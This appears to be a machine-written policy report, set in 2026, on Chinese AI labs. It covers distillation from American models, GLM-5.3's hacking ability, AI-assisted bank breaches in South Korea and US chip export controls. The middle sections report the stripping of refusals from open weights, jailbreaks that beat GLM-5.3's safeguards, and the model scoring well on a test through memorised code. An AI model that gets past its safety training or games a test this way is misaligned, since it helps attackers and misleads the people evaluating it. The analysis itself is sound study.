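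| OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples | 10 billion |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning data | 20 billion |
| Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges with Claude | 150–400 billion |
| Text used to train the original V3 | 14.8 trillion |

The OpenThoughts figure comes from *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book. Even 400 billion tokens is under 3 per cent of the text used to train V3, but a model learns much more from a curated solution than from an average web page. Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

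DeepSeek's use of Claude may have grown since. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint says Anthropic had disrupted attacks from seven Chinese labs by September, the largest linked to Alibaba. The Ukrainian news site 24tv, in a rather sensational article, adds that Anthropic caught Moonshot and DeepSeek passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. It puts DeepSeek's share at 12.1 million requests in two weeks of July. A lab might do this to train on the answers, or because it is short of chips to serve its customers. Either way, forwarding requests would make the company's app look better than its model. It couldn't have improved CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4, because CAISI ran the model on servers it had rented itself.

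Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Its evidence includes smaller models trained on R1's outputs and Olmo 3, which matched or beat open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens, partly through distillation. Savings of that size would explain a good part of how Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, though K2.5 also came out later, when more people knew how to train such models. Epoch calls its evidence patchy. Much of it comes from small models trained on the outputs of large ones, while the leading Chinese models are very large.

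If Chinese labs could simply copy American models, they should also need fewer experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public, and Epoch AI found that both spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, as OpenAI does. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, which fits the idea that it was learning from others, but Z.ai's share was not larger. A comparison of three companies is too small to show whether copying reduces the need for experiments.

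Copying American models has probably saved some Chinese labs a good deal of time and compute, especially in skills that were new to them, such as operating software tools. But the evidence doesn't support calling it the core of their progress. To measure its contribution properly, a lab would have to train the same model with and without data from American models, and no Chinese lab has published such a comparison.

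### What it would take to stop it

The agencies want AI companies to check customers' identities more strictly. Anthropic has already tightened checks on its programmes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. Honest students and small firms therefore bear much of the burden.

When fraudulent accounts are rare, automatic detection can flag more honest customers than fraudulent ones, a problem familiar from medical screening. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so more than four in five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. For example, a small software firm that leaves an AI agent running all night can look a lot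 like a lab collecting training data.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the agencies' proposals, which include giving suspected distillers shallower reasoning and switching them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures make mistakes in identifying distillers more harmful, because an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse code and not know why. Companies could also add random noise to everyone's answers, but stronger protection makes the model less accurate. The agencies advise telling safety researchers and outside testers when a model changes, since otherwise their results could be wrong.

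Hiding reasoning traces also has drawbacks. It makes answers harder for users to check, and Lambert notes that some prominent early research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's visible traces.

Sharing intelligence seems more promising, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them. Anthropic says reports from other companies helped it confirm some of its attributions. The White House plans to share what it knows and help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International. But this would let more companies, and the government, see data about customers' accounts.

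The administration is also considering how to hold foreign companies accountable. Sanctions would not degrade anyone's answers, but they would need convincing proof of who did what, and Beijing has promised "resolute countermeasures". Congress is considering its own bills. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert warns that lawmakers who confuse an ordinary training method with fraud could penalise American companies that build on Chinese models.

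None of these measures would cut the labs off completely. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that labs can buy other people's conversations with American models. They can also learn from each other's open models, which Lambert says sometimes work better for this than the strongest closed ones, or pay Chinese experts to write solutions. Interconnected, in *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a complete cut-off to be a temporary setback, hurting independent labs such as Moonshot more than Alibaba or ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data. Whatever Chinese labs have already learned from American models would remain in the weights they have published.

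## Does releasing powerful Chinese models openly spread dangerous cyber capability?

Once Z.ai has published a model's weights, it cannot control the copies. If it found a serious problem, it could release a safer version, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep using and sharing it.

Removing a published model's refusals is also fairly cheap. Developers make a model refuse to help with crimes by adjusting its weights, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China put the cost of doing this to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of compute.

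Further training can add abilities too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole improvement to further training on the same base model and says that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. CAISI's July test of GLM-5.2 therefore measured what the model could do then, which was a good deal less than it could do with further training. Few criminals could afford such training, but a government could.

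A model can be useful to criminals without being exceptionally good at hacking. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. A gang with a private copy of a fairly good model could use it at every stage of a break-in, with no company watching. Saxe contrasts GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders because it was so good at building attacks.

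### How GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos

On 17 September 2026, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

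Anthropic's main test was ExploitBench, the set of Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 had done badly in July. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (code that turns a flaw into a working attack) in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The table adds Z.ai's own results, from KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

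| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and verifying flaws) | Z.ai | 77.2% | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, overall score | Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | Anthropic | – | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program | Anthropic | 0% | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |

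A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could be due to chance. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 may have succeeded every time on as few as five flaws, or only occasionally on a larger number. Either result would be useful to an attacker, who can let the model fail repeatedly on their own machine before attacking anyone.

But by August, Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched the newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind it at exploiting them. The overall ExploitBench score gives credit for partial attacks, so it is much higher than the share of complete exploits. Z.ai had an incentive to report good results, but its figure for GLM-5.2 is close to the 21 and 24 per cent in earlier government results. The House committees write that the US can no longer assume it has a safe six-month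 lead in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of a four-month lead supports them, though it also means that Z.ai had not caught up.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it would gain customers if businesses came to see open Chinese models as dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that the company is also considering a stock market listing and wants governments to regulate AI. CAISI published its assessment before Anthropic did, but it is part of the US government, which has blacklisted Z.ai.

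Findings from other testers make it harder to dismiss the results as American lobbying. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This finding agrees with Z.ai's own claim.

Irregular, a security firm that also tests American models, had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated attacks, each with several stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

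Irregular also found that some hacking scores may be unreliable because models can remember code from training. In a separate test, it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Such memory is much less help against a company's private software. But Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory probably doesn't explain why GLM-5.3 scored so close to Mythos Preview.

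### Z.ai's precautions

Z.ai treated the model as dangerous. It held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company told Reuters (Baptista and Chen) that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The Reuters article also quotes the view that Chinese labs are becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights.

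The training is the only one of these protections that is part of the weights. Z.ai can screen requests and monitor the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without those systems.

Z.ai's safety training had some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that the released version of GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models when testers asked plainly. But simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated attempts, and Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. After Anthropic altered the weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests and could still do most of its normal work. Outsiders can't alter Claude this way because they don't have its weights. Much of the contrast between the two companies therefore comes from how they release their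 models, and would remain even if Z.ai's safety training were as good as Anthropic's.

Running the full model privately takes too much computing power for an amateur with a laptop. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash needs less, and in one of Anthropic's tests it turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's work and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40. Such an exploit mainly endangers those who are slow to install updates, as hospitals and small firms often are.

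American labs also let customers use models that are good at hacking, but they record who those customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable models, while Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 lasted two weeks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

### What happened at the South Korean banks

The House committees cite South Korea as "an early warning" of what open Chinese models will do. Within a few days of 1 October 2026, seven financial firms there reported leaks that affected more than 67,000 people, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers. The leaked records included names, contact details, incomes, loan limits and resident registration numbers. The country's financial regulator saw no sign that the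 intruders had taken anything directly usable for payments.

The intruders avoided the banks' core networks. They repeatedly probed less protected systems that employees, contractors and loan agents used, and probably also tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches. At Shinhan they seem to have got in through an outside system for loan brokers, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*.

Investigators of the hacks on South Korean banks found traces of Artex, a Chinese-language hacking tool, on a server they believe the attackers used. American officials later suspected the same tool in the breaches of US agencies. A South Korean official told AFP it was "highly likely" that Artex had played a part in the bank hacks. President Lee Jae Myung was more careful and told his cabinet on 6 October only that "signs have emerged" of AI in some of the attacks, according to The Business Times' *South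 Korea investigates possible use of AI in hacks on its banks* (2026). At that point the authorities hadn't established that AI carried out the attacks, or who was responsible.

The link to DeepSeek comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which published its findings the next day. CrowdStrike suggested that the attacker mainly ran Artex on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code. The House committees attribute their account to "public reports", so it doesn't independently confirm CrowdStrike's.

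CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session, someone asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, after first entering a birth date that would have made the researcher 19, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). Police had traced 28 internet addresses by 8 October, but most only hid the attacker's real location, and none of these findings points to the Chinese government.

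V4.1-Flash also doesn't seem to represent a new level of hacking skill. It scored zero on Anthropic's test of whether a model can take full control of a program. Its predecessor, V4 Flash, failed to complete an exploit in any scenario of another test, described in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*. But a model doesn't need that kind of skill to get into a neglected loan brokers' system with someone else's password.

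The model more likely saved labour. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, said that people would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. He may be right, but criminals were using ordinary scripts to try stolen passwords on many websites long before language models existed. Nobody has published an estimate of how far the same attacker would have got without AI. If Lim is right, the case fits Saxe's argument, because a model that can't do the hardest part of hacking still helped somebody reach seven firms in a few days.

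The case is weaker evidence against open weights in particular. Artex can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the attacker used V4.1-Flash through DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek had records of the requests and could have cut him off, as an American company could. CrowdStrike's findings, as The Korea Times reports them, don't show where the model was running.

### What defenders gain

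Software maintainers can use a capable model to find flaws in their own code before criminals do. Z.ai made this case for publishing GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had warned of such a monopoly in June 2026. A bank outside the United States has some reason to share his concern. If it relies on an American model to check its code, it has to send that code to an American company, and the company or the US government can cut off its access at any time.

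Z.ai says it and Chinese security teams used its systems to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview helped find more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for trusted defenders. Both counts come from the developers. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it.

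When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of its 2,436 findings, about 2 per cent, and was still notifying the affected projects about the rest. It planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. Anyone who downloaded them could start looking for the same flaws, probably before volunteers had fixed most of them. A longer delay would have given defenders more of the benefit. UK AISI says the shrinking gap between open and closed models also leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

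Some security researchers doubt that any one model matters this much. Axios reported in June that they can already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and the security company Aisle claimed that its own AI tools beat Mythos at several tasks. Aisle is advertising its product, but if the claim is even partly true, withholding a model protects less than its developer hopes, and releasing one openly adds less danger.

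### Washington restricts its own models

Fear of AI-assisted hacking also led the US government to limit who could use American models. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 worldwide, and customers began to question whether they could rely on American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about a week before the newspaper described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese companies. GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

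Critics could reasonably complain that Washington had weakened defenders in friendly countries while attackers could still use Chinese models. A security team in Seoul or Berlin that followed the rules lost access to the best tool, but a criminal gang could download GLM-5.2 as easily as before.

In June, though, the gang was getting a much weaker tool. GLM-5.2 never took full control of a program in Anthropic's test, so the restrictions kept a real ability away from foreign attackers as well as foreign defenders. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers had something close to Mythos Preview, and the restrictions withheld only Mythos 5's advantage over GLM-5.3. A policy of this kind therefore delays the spread of such abilities by a few months at most.

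Those months are useful if defenders spend them fixing vulnerabilities. Glasswing's partners could do that for widely used software, and everyone who installs the patches benefits, including people in countries that Washington has shut out. But American software companies are unlikely to look for flaws in a system that South Korean loan brokers use. Its owners have to do that themselves, and they need a good model that they are allowed to use.

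## Do limits on chips slow Chinese labs, and what do they cost?

The US government can't recall a model that Z.ai has already published, but it can try to limit the chips Z.ai uses to train the next one. It has tried since October 2022, and has changed how strict the limits are several times. Supporters credit the limits with much of the American lead in AI. Critics think they push China to build its own chips and deprive American companies of a large market.

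### How the rules decide which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, mostly controls AI chips by performance, not by name. A company needs a licence to ship a chip above the performance limits to China, and BIS can refuse to grant one. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia's best chips, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

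The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. An AI model's work consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS takes the greatest number of times a chip could do this in a second, in trillions (MacTOPS), and gives the formula in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

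The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Chips typically process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a chip's score is about the same with either.

Nvidia advertises up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, which it launched in 2022. That figure assumes the chip can skip many numbers because they are zero. Without this shortcut, the speed is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Nvidia already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

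If BIS looked only at TPP, a company could sell several small chips that each stayed under the limit and together did the work of a large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is 19.4.

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay under these limits. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2023 that the H20 could do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on the same area of silicon. That gives it a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368 and a density of 2.9. A data-centre chip that meets any condition in the table needs an export licence for China, although under the last two conditions the seller can sometimes notify BIS instead.

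| Condition | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Met (15,832) | Not met (2,368) |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Met (density 19.4) | Not met (density 2.9) |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Above the range | Missed by 32 TPP points |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Above the range | Not met (density 2.9) |

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, but SemiAnalysis reported that it could read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. That makes it the better chip for some jobs. To write one new token for a single user, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters has to fetch all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes at least 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20. Processing power matters more when the chip reads a prompt, because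 it can work on all the tokens together. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 1.4 quadrillion operations, or 0.7 seconds on an H100 and 4.7 on an H20, if both run at full speed.

Training resembles the second job, so the limits slow training much more than they slow a chatbot's replies. But in reinforcement learning, a model must write huge numbers of attempts, and the H20 is well suited to that.

### What each revision left open

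The October 2022 controls restricted chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit on how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but had a slower connection to other chips. DeepSeek trained the original V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers worked around the slow connection by assigning 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips.

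In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection limit with a performance density threshold, which put the H800 under control, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The revision also extended licensing to 43 countries because China was using some of them to get round the rules, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 BIS added controls on more chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The December controls mainly affect China's ability to make its own AI chips.

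A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exemptions for close allies and small orders. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Friendly governments also complained. In May 2025, before anyone had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration promised a replacement but left its terms largely undecided.

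The US changed its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that Washington would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

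On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The chip has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and faster memory, so it is well above the limits BIS had defended for three years. BIS put the decision into effect in January by promising to consider each license application on its merits (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A US laboratory must test samples of the chips (JD Supra), and China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do (Federal Register, 2026).

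Few of the chips reached China. Nvidia reported in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases, and the company later stopped shipping the H200 there, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia servers and sell time on them to a lab in Beijing without the chips ever entering China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in these years. Many of the resulting data centres also serve customers with no connection to China.

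BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to close this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers access by companies from other arms-embargoed countries, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already provide that much access have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

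The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 757 H100s. DeepSeek needed just under two months to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757, it would have needed about five months. A Chinese lab could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips without exceeding the limit, but it could not train a much larger one in a reasonable time.

Exporters have to identify their customers' customers and who owns them. If a data centre won't provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about any Chinese users. BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

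The rule still has gaps. National Law Review points out that it covers exports, so its text does not stop a Chinese company from renting American chips located in the United States. BIS also exempted the recommender systems that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A company could train a language model on the same chips that run its recommender system, and an exporter would have trouble finding out.

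BIS also claims that some of this renting had been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". Data-centre owners who relied on the government's apparent tolerance may now face penalties for contracts they thought were lawful.

### The case for denial

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known argument for strict controls in January 2025, a few days after DeepSeek released R1. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling by about a factor of four each year, and that DeepSeek's savings were roughly what this trend predicted. He therefore rejected the popular view that R1 proved good engineering could replace chips. When training gets cheaper, he argued, companies train better models for the same money, so whoever has more chips also gains more from each improvement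 in efficiency.

He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, perhaps by 2026 or 2027, would take millions of chips. He thought smugglers could hide tens of thousands of chips but hardly millions, so good enforcement could determine whether both countries had such systems or only the United States and its allies did. He also argued that R1 didn't show that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the controls covered them.

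Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations examined whether Chinese factories could make up for the restricted US chips. In late 2025 he estimated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia that year and only 2 per cent as much in 2027. Nvidia improves its chips quickly and makes many more of them each year. Huawei's factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the company's published plans showed a 2026 chip with less processing power than its predecessor.

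Saif Khan, who worked on chip policy in the Biden administration, sees chip sales to China as a danger in themselves, because Chinese companies would use the chips long before Chinese factories could have supplied anything similar. In December 2025, he and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire more than twenty times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. They estimated that unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce the US advantage to less than seven times, and possibly to near parity.

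### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks a ban on all chip sales to China would give Huawei a protected home market. He has estimated China's AI chip market at $50 billion. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will spend much of that money on Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers will use it to hire engineers and improve their designs, and can then compete with Nvidia abroad.

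Software makes the effect last, because most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA tools, and moving to another company's chips takes months of work. A lab that stays with CUDA remains dependent on an American supplier. Once Chinese labs have rewritten their code for Huawei's chips, they have much less reason to return to Nvidia, and companies in Brazil or Indonesia that download their models may find they run best on Huawei's chips too. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) argued that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, provided that Americans get the best chips first and in larger numbers.

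David Sacks made a similar argument when he was the White House AI czar. He didn't want to sell China the best chips, but he thought less capable ones could take a good share of the market from Huawei. Controlled sales also preserve some leverage, since the United States can stop shipments to customers who have come to depend on them.

Nvidia profits from these sales. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, is under investigation for smuggling them to China. The investigation is a good reason to look closely at how Nvidia checked its customers, but it has no bearing on whether a ban would help Huawei.

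Beijing's own behaviour poses a harder problem for Huang and Sacks. In 2026 Washington offered to sell the H200, but Chinese officials limited purchases. Sacks himself had suggested in December 2025 that China was turning the chips down because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If Beijing has already decided not to depend on Nvidia, Washington can't change that by lifting controls. But Huang could reply that the controls convinced Beijing to seek independence, and that Chinese officials restrict American chips because they know Huawei would otherwise lose customers.

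Whether Nvidia's sales hurt Huawei in the short run depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 chips and Huawei can produce only 20. Nvidia could sell 80 without taking any customers from Huawei, and China would have five times as many chips. Sales would start to displace Chinese production only when Chinese factories could meet most of the demand. Judging by McGuire's and Khan's figures, this was still a long way off in 2025, so their argument is stronger for now. Huang's case is mainly about the following decade, when Chinese factories may be able to produce enough.

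American companies bear most of the direct cost of the controls, but companies in other countries are affected too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that Israeli chip designers will have trouble getting their products made under the November rule unless BIS has already approved them, since Israel isn't on the list of trusted countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia now have to hand over information about their customers' owners or lose their supply of chips. Each policy change also gives foreign buyers reason to wonder whether American chips will come with new conditions in a year.

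### How many chips China gets anyway

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how much AI computing power China has. A few estimates from 2024 and 2025 suggest roughly how much comes from each main source. The last column converts these estimates into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, based on total processing performance (TPP).

| Source | Estimate | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
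| Legal H20 sales, 2024 | About 1 million (SemiAnalysis forecast) | 150,000 |
| Smuggling, 2024 | About 140,000 | 140,000, if all were H100s |
| Huawei's output, 2025 | At most 200,000 (BIS) | 150,000, if all were its 910C |
| One rental deal in Indonesia, 2025 | About 2,300 Nvidia Blackwells | 5,200 |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the smuggling estimate for the Center for a New American Security, and they thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Prosecutors have since charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Even Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He said that Nvidia hadn't sold restricted chips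 to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

Members of Congress were not satisfied. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in private, Representative Brian Mast said the company probably had the controls of a video game chip maker (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Nvidia has since hired a chief compliance officer and built a system called Fleet Intelligence to detect smuggled chips.

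Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress the figure for Huawei in June 2025. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That would be more than Kessler expected, and a sign that Chinese production is growing quickly. But some of Huawei's earlier output relied on a foreign manufacturer. TSMC had made over two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's chips, apparently without knowing who they were for, because a front company placed the order. The November rule makes such orders harder by giving factories fewer ways to treat an unfamiliar designer's chip as harmless.

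The rental deal shows how much computing power Chinese companies could rent before November. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwells, the generation after the H200, in Indonesia. The contract gave a fairly obscure company nearly seven times the computing power that a data centre can now offer Chinese customers without a licence. Senator Tim Scott said at the December hearing that Chinese developers were reportedly using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their models (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

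The controls seem to let many chips through but still limit China a great deal. The three large sources in the table add up to about 440,000 H100s over two years, while the analyst firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation in 2024. TPP ignores memory and software, so it probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are. Chinese labs have found them difficult to train on.

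### What the labs say, and what their models show

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. Executives have reasons to say such things, because scarcity makes their results look more impressive. But DeepSeek had little to gain from explaining a specific weakness in its own product, as it did in its technical report on V3.2. It wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it had received less training compute.

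The measured lag of Chinese models has stayed within a range of several months since 2023, though one might expect it to grow each year if compute is scarce. This seems to count against Amodei, but a simple calculation with invented numbers shows that a large difference in chips can produce a small lag.

Suppose that each year, each country's computing power triples and better methods make each chip three times as productive. Every lab's effective compute then grows ninefold a year. A Chinese lab with a tenth as much compute as its American rival needs tenfold growth to reach the rival's present level, which takes ln 10 / ln 9 years, or 12.6 months. If copying American models and reading published research triples the Chinese lab's effective compute, it needs only 3.3-fold growth, which takes 6.6 months.

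| Chinese compute as a share of American | Lag without copying | Lag with a threefold saving |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 8.8 months | 2.8 months |
| One tenth | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| One twentieth | 16.4 months | 10.4 months |

In this example, halving China's chip supply lengthens its lag by less than four months. That would matter to a government that wants the largest possible lead, but it would be hard to detect, because testers using different benchmarks in the same season disagree about the lag by about that much, as they did over DeepSeek V4.

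Too many other things changed at the same time to tell from the lag alone whether the controls work. American companies blocked more of the accounts that labs used for distillation. Beijing itself kept some American chips out. Labs trained on chips they had bought before each new rule, so a control could take a year or more to affect their models. Scarcity may even have helped a little by giving DeepSeek a strong reason to develop memory-saving methods, though it might have developed them anyway.

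Chip counts are better evidence than the lags. They show that Chinese labs have much less compute than American ones, which fits the Chinese labs' own complaints, so the controls probably slow Chinese labs. But nobody has shown that the delay is longer than several months, or that it will last once Chinese chip factories improve.

### Treasury, Commerce and the president

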